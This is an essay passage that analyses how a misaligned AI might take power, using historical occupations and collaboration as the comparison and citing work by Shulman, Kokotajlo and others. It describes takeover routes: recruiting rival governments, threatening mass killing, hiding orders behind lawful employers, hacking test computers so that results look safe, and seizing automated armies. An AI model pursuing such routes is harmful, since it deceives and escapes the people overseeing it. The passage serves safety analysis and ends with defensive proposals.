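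Several of Kokotajlo's readers thought he had given too little weight to disease. He replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had been driven out, that it also killed Cortés's native allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. His reply is fairly convincing about the allies, since Cortés had begun to win them over before the epidemic. But three successful conquests are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo, who admits he is not a historian, writes that his cases prove nothing about AI.

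The conquests are better evidence about the allies' judgment. The cities that joined Cortés treated the Spaniards as one more power in a local struggle and helped them defeat a rival the cities already knew and hated. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Vichy's ministers made a similar mistake when they expected to use Germany against the French left and earn a place in the new Europe.

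In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman applied this pattern to modern states. A country that had fallen behind in AI might give a rogue system land and computers in return for technology. Its leaders might know the bargain was dangerous but fear that a rival would accept if they refused. Patel doubted that any government would be so stupid. Shulman replied that the AI could deliver some benefits at once, so that its partners could check them, and could combine offers with threats. He thought human factions pursuing their own interests might do much of the subjugating of humanity themselves.

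Shulman treated persuasion as one of several tools an AI could use, and he expected a lot of resistance to it. He also thought that an AI able to make its allies much stronger would need fewer of them. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, a figure that covers every route, including some that need no willing helpers.

### Power handed over without a conquest

People might also use AI to seize power. Coups have usually depended on soldiers showing up and officials continuing to work, and either group could refuse. If AI systems did enough of that work, a small group of plotters could manage with far less cooperation. This would be the reverse of indirect rule by an AI, because people would be directing the AI.

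A dictator who ruled through AI systems could end up as their intermediary. If he had replaced most of his officials with these systems, he would have few people left to check what the systems were doing. If they were misaligned, he would have given them control of the state, and he might keep issuing orders without knowing that the orders had little effect. The remaining officials would still be obeying a human head of government, so they would not have to decide whether to serve an AI.

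Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. Labour receives about 60 percent of American output, and consumers, who live mostly on their earnings, account for about 70 percent of spending. As AI systems become better and cheaper than workers, firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Even the most murderous governments of the past depended on people and risked collapse if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that Kulveit and colleagues fear AI could remove.

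This resembles how Dutch mayors were drawn in, since each step is small and looks much like the one before. But here no occupier is making the demands. A manager who lets a system choose suppliers this year and staff the next is trying to keep the firm in business, and may never face an order that they should obviously refuse.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas people notice what is happening, disagree about it and organise. The French labour draft supports him, because it drove into resistance many people who had put up with the payments to Germany. But they had put up with those payments largely because they could blame the war for the shortages.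 Opposition to AI may therefore depend on whether people can see who is responsible for their losses, which is harder when there has been no conquest.

### The conditions that made officials serve

Officials in occupied countries had several reasons to stay at work. An AI seeking control could offer some of the same reasons, but which ones would depend on whether it acted openly.

| Condition | In occupied countries | For an AI seeking control |
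|---|---|---|
| A visible victory | France fell in six weeks, and Japan surrendered | Absent while people can still switch it off |
| A legal reason to stay in post | The Hague rules, the French armistice and ministers' instructions | Absent in an open takeover, but present if orders come through a lawful government or employer |
| A native figurehead | Pétain, Hirohito and the Danish king | Possible if a human leader depends on it |
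| Pay and protection | Salaries continued, and officials who obeyed were usually safe from the occupier | It could pay people now, but could protect them only if it controlled force |
| Shared ideology | Few admired the occupier, but many shared its enemies | Probably few sympathisers, but many people with rivals to defeat |
| A believable future for those who serve | In 1940 many expected a German Europe, and the Americans did not plan to stay in Japan | Doubtful, because it might soon replace its helpers |

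The most important difference between a hostile AI today and an occupier is that the AI has not already won. In June 1940 a French prefect could see German soldiers in the street and knew that his own army had stopped fighting. An official approached by a hostile AI today could report it to the police, and its developer could turn it off. Helping it would mean joining a conspiracy that would probably fail, and most of the people who served Germany would never have joined one like that.

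Officials' beliefs about who has won can matter more than who actually has. Jedlička uses the example of a bank that fails because its customers wrongly think it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. In the same way, officials might give in to an AI that had not won, if each expected the others to give in. Widespread talk of an inevitable AI takeover could make this more likely. It could also make people resist earlier. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI may cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

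Shulman describes one way an AI could win without an army of occupation. If the AI could credibly threaten to kill most of a country's people, the government might agree not to interfere with it, even without trusting the AI's promises. The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam shows how such a threat can work. The evidence from occupied Europe would apply most directly to this scenario.

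A misaligned AI could more easily give officials a legal reason to obey than win a victory, provided that it stayed hidden behind people who already had authority. The armistice turned German demands into instructions from a French minister. Similarly, a government that lawfully adopted an AI system for drafting orders could unintentionally turn a misaligned system's demands into official instructions, and the officials who received them would have all the usual reasons to comply. A figurehead would also help the AI, much as Hirohito helped the Americans, and a leader who depended on the system's advice could serve as one without knowing it.

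Some people think it might be fine, or even good, for AI systems to take over, and Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay responds to that view. Nobody knows how many of them would act on it. In occupied France, few people volunteered out of ideological conviction, and Germany got more help from officials who thought cooperation would help them against communists or protect French sovereignty. An AI that offered a party or government an advantage over its opponents would not have to persuade anyone that AI should rule.

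### Whether helpers could trust its promises

Germany needed Belgian coal and Dutch food throughout the war, and it needed Belgians and Dutchmen to supply them, so officials had some reason to expect the occupier to keep dealing with them. An AI that was building robots and software to do its helpers' work would give them reason to expect the opposite, because once it could do without them, it would gain nothing by keeping its promises. Helpers who saw this coming would have less reason to cooperate now, just as the local leader in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model would stop working if he knew the relationship was about to end.

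An AI might partly get round this by paying in advance, as Shulman suggests. It might also argue that it could easily keep its word, because a system that controlled most of the world's resources could give its former helpers comfortable lives with a tiny share of them. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the AI caring at least slightly about its promises or its helpers, and the helpers would have no good way of checking whether it did. If it cared about neither, saving even that tiny share could be reason enough to abandon them.

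People have often trusted conquerors who had no lasting reason to treat them well. Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies are the obvious example, although a commenter on Kokotajlo's talk noted that they kept a favoured status after the conquest. Vichy kept offering Germany more even as it stood to gain less in return. A sound argument that the AI would betray its helpers might therefore deter fewer people than it should, particularly if they were frightened or thought a rival would take their place.

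People whose survival is threatened may accept a promise they doubt. Shulman imagines a government choosing between certain destruction now and surrender to an AI that might or might not treat its people well. Surrender could be the better choice even if the AI's offer had a low chance of being honest. The difficulty of making believable promises therefore protects people mainly when they can safely refuse.

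### Supervision by cheap copies

Germany began the occupation of northern France with about one administrator for every 13,000 people. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be about one for every 26 people in the world. The comparison favors the AI, because it assumes that all the computing power used in training would go to governing, and the cost estimates behind it date from 2022 or earlier. With a hundredth as many copies, the AI would still have about five times as many supervisors per person as Germany had in France.

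These supervisors would also understand the paperwork. Japanese officials could delete a concept from the Japanese text of a law while leaving it in the English version, because few Americans could read both. French clerks could leave horses off a list and expect nobody to compare it with last year's. A system that read every language and every file would notice such omissions at once. Much of the freedom officials had to protect people under occupation came from the occupier's ignorance. In Utrecht, for example, Dutch detectives were able to let Jews go because the Germans supervised them loosely.

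But files are only as accurate as the people who fill them in. If a clerk and a farmer agree to report eight horses instead of ten, an AI with no camera in the barn has the same problem as the German district commander. Shulman points out that billions of phones already contain cameras and microphones, and he thinks an AI in control of a territory could use them to crush any rebellion. Before it gained that control, though, widespread spying would be one of the surest ways for the AI to reveal itself.

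Close supervision could also make officials less useful. Werner Best thought the French would accept regulations more readily from their own officials, and Bousquet's police worked hard partly to keep the Germans from interfering. If an AI checked every decision, its officials would have little independence left to defend, and the public might come to see them only as the AI's servants.

An AI might instead conceal that it was giving the orders. In the hypothetical horse register of 1941, the farmer might never have met a German, but the prefect knew he was serving the Germans. If the instructions came from an AI, even the prefect might not know whom he was serving. Most of the conditions in the table would then no longer matter, because a person who believes he is working for his usual employer does not ask whether the AI has won or will keep its promises.

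The disguise would limit the AI to requests that the supposed employer might plausibly make, because a strange enough order would lead somebody to call to check. The AI could also lose this help quickly. Dutch policemen who disliked arresting Jews took several weeks to become unreliable, but officials who discovered that an AI had tricked them might stop cooperating within a day.

Shulman sees a further obstacle that no human conspiracy has faced. As long as developers train and test AI systems, they can reward whatever behaviour they rate most highly, including providing evidence that exposes a plot. A misaligned system would have to keep its secret while people deliberately tempted it to reveal itself. He thinks this makes its position extraordinarily difficult, but he also fears that a system could hack the computers running the tests, in which case reassuring results would not be evidence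 of safety.

### How long an AI would need people

An AI's need for human helpers would shrink as its power grew. Early on, it would need people to hold property and do physical work, but it would have little to offer them besides money and promises. After a visible victory, it could offer officials safety and a living, but by then it might have machines to do their jobs. The occupation model would fit best in the period between, when the AI was already too dangerous to resist but could not yet run farms, power stations and towns without people.

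Estimates of how long that period would last differ widely. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted civilian factories to make weapons in wartime. Until there were enough robots, AI systems might coach unskilled workers through construction work over their phones. People would then supply labour, and the AI would have less use for their expertise. An occupier needs a food officer who knows the farms, but an AI that could coach a newcomer through the job could replace a food officer who refused to cooperate.

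An AI that waited might not even need to recruit people. In one of Shulman's scenarios, governments that distrust each other build automated armies and factories while misaligned systems secretly control the software. The takeover comes when somebody gives an order and the machines do not obey. The people who built the machines would have helped the AI more than any collaborator, without choosing to serve it.

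How an AI treated a country's institutions would also depend on what it wanted from the country. Patel suggested that conquerors spare populations partly because the people are much of what makes a territory valuable. Germany kept Danish officials at work because it wanted food, but it had no such use for the Polish authorities. If an AI wanted only energy, minerals and space for its computers, it might treat human institutions more as Germany treated Poland's once it could manage without them. An AI's dependence on human intermediaries is therefore dangerous because it gives the AI a reason to recruit them, but it also gives people some bargaining power while it lasts.

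### Slow institutions and limited capabilities

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most developed sceptical view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will hold back its effects more than any limit on capabilities. A new drug, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials, however fast a system designed it. They regard existing institutions as an important source of stability, though one in need of serious reform.

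In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the usual picture of AI as a rival power, something like a separate species. If they are right, comparing AI with an occupier is misleading, because there would be many separate tools under human control and no single ruler looking for intermediaries. The comparison holds only if AI systems keep a goal over long periods and coordinate to pursue it.

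Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced quickly. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Taking over a country would be an extremely open-ended task, and every mistake could expose the attempt. The result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

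Institutions that change slowly offer less protection than they may seem to. Indirect rule appealed to occupiers because it did not require institutions to change. In occupied France, tax offices kept collecting, banks kept buying government bonds, and the money went to Germany. An office that depended on AI for its records and correspondence might likewise keep running as usual if the AI began to pursue other goals. Institutions that adopt AI slowly are safer while people can still do the work without it. If organisational change is as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect, an AI seeking control would need human staff for longer, which would make the evidence from occupations more relevant.

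### What past refusals suggest for defence

The Norwegian teachers knew which demand they were rejecting, whereas each Dutch official had to decide alone when his work had begun to help the enemy more than the population. Governments and employers could decide in advance which instructions nobody should follow, even if they arrive through ordinary channels. For example, a rule might make any order to cut power, move troops or detain people invalid unless a named person has confirmed it face to face or by another means the AI does not control. An official who broke such a rule could not tell himself that he was just doing his job.

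Officials also need to be able to refuse together. An official who thinks he is alone in objecting has good reason to obey, and an AI that carried an office's messages could give him that impression by delaying or altering what his colleagues wrote. Regular in-person meetings and a telephone system independent of the AI would make this harder. They would cost little, but staff would have to keep using them even in years when they seemed pointless.

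Refusal is effective only where the work depends on people. Quisling could not replace thousands of teachers, but a government with AI tutors might have tried. Keeping some people in the police, the armed forces and the management of power and communications would preserve their ability to refuse. This would be expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states to remove them. They know of no concrete and plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence, and they think that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues, who are much less alarmed, also treat alignment as only one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected.

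It would also help if people could see that they had not been defeated. Officials in 1940 gave in partly because nobody could show them that Germany might lose. Regular drills in which staff shut down AI systems and ran essential services without them would give officials a reason to think resistance could work. The drills would also show where shutting down a system would now do so much harm that nobody would believe a threat to do it.

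Divisions between countries would be harder to repair. Cortés found allies because many cities feared the Aztecs more than they feared him, and a government that feared its rivals more than a rogue AI might likewise side with the AI. Shulman thinks it is clearly in the major powers' interest to credibly assure one another that they are not racing ahead with dangerous systems. Less powerful states would also need to benefit from such an agreement, because those are the states he expects an AI to approach with offers of technology.

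The threat of punishment could deter people from helping an AI, but it could also discourage those who already had from confessing. The prospect of trials after the war gave French officials a reason to hesitate, but the Milice kept fighting alongside Germany because its members had gone too far to expect forgiveness. Someone who had rented property for an AI or passed on its orders before realising what it was might keep quiet for the same reason. A law that punished knowing help severely but treated early confession leniently would give that person a reason to come forward while the AI could still be stopped.
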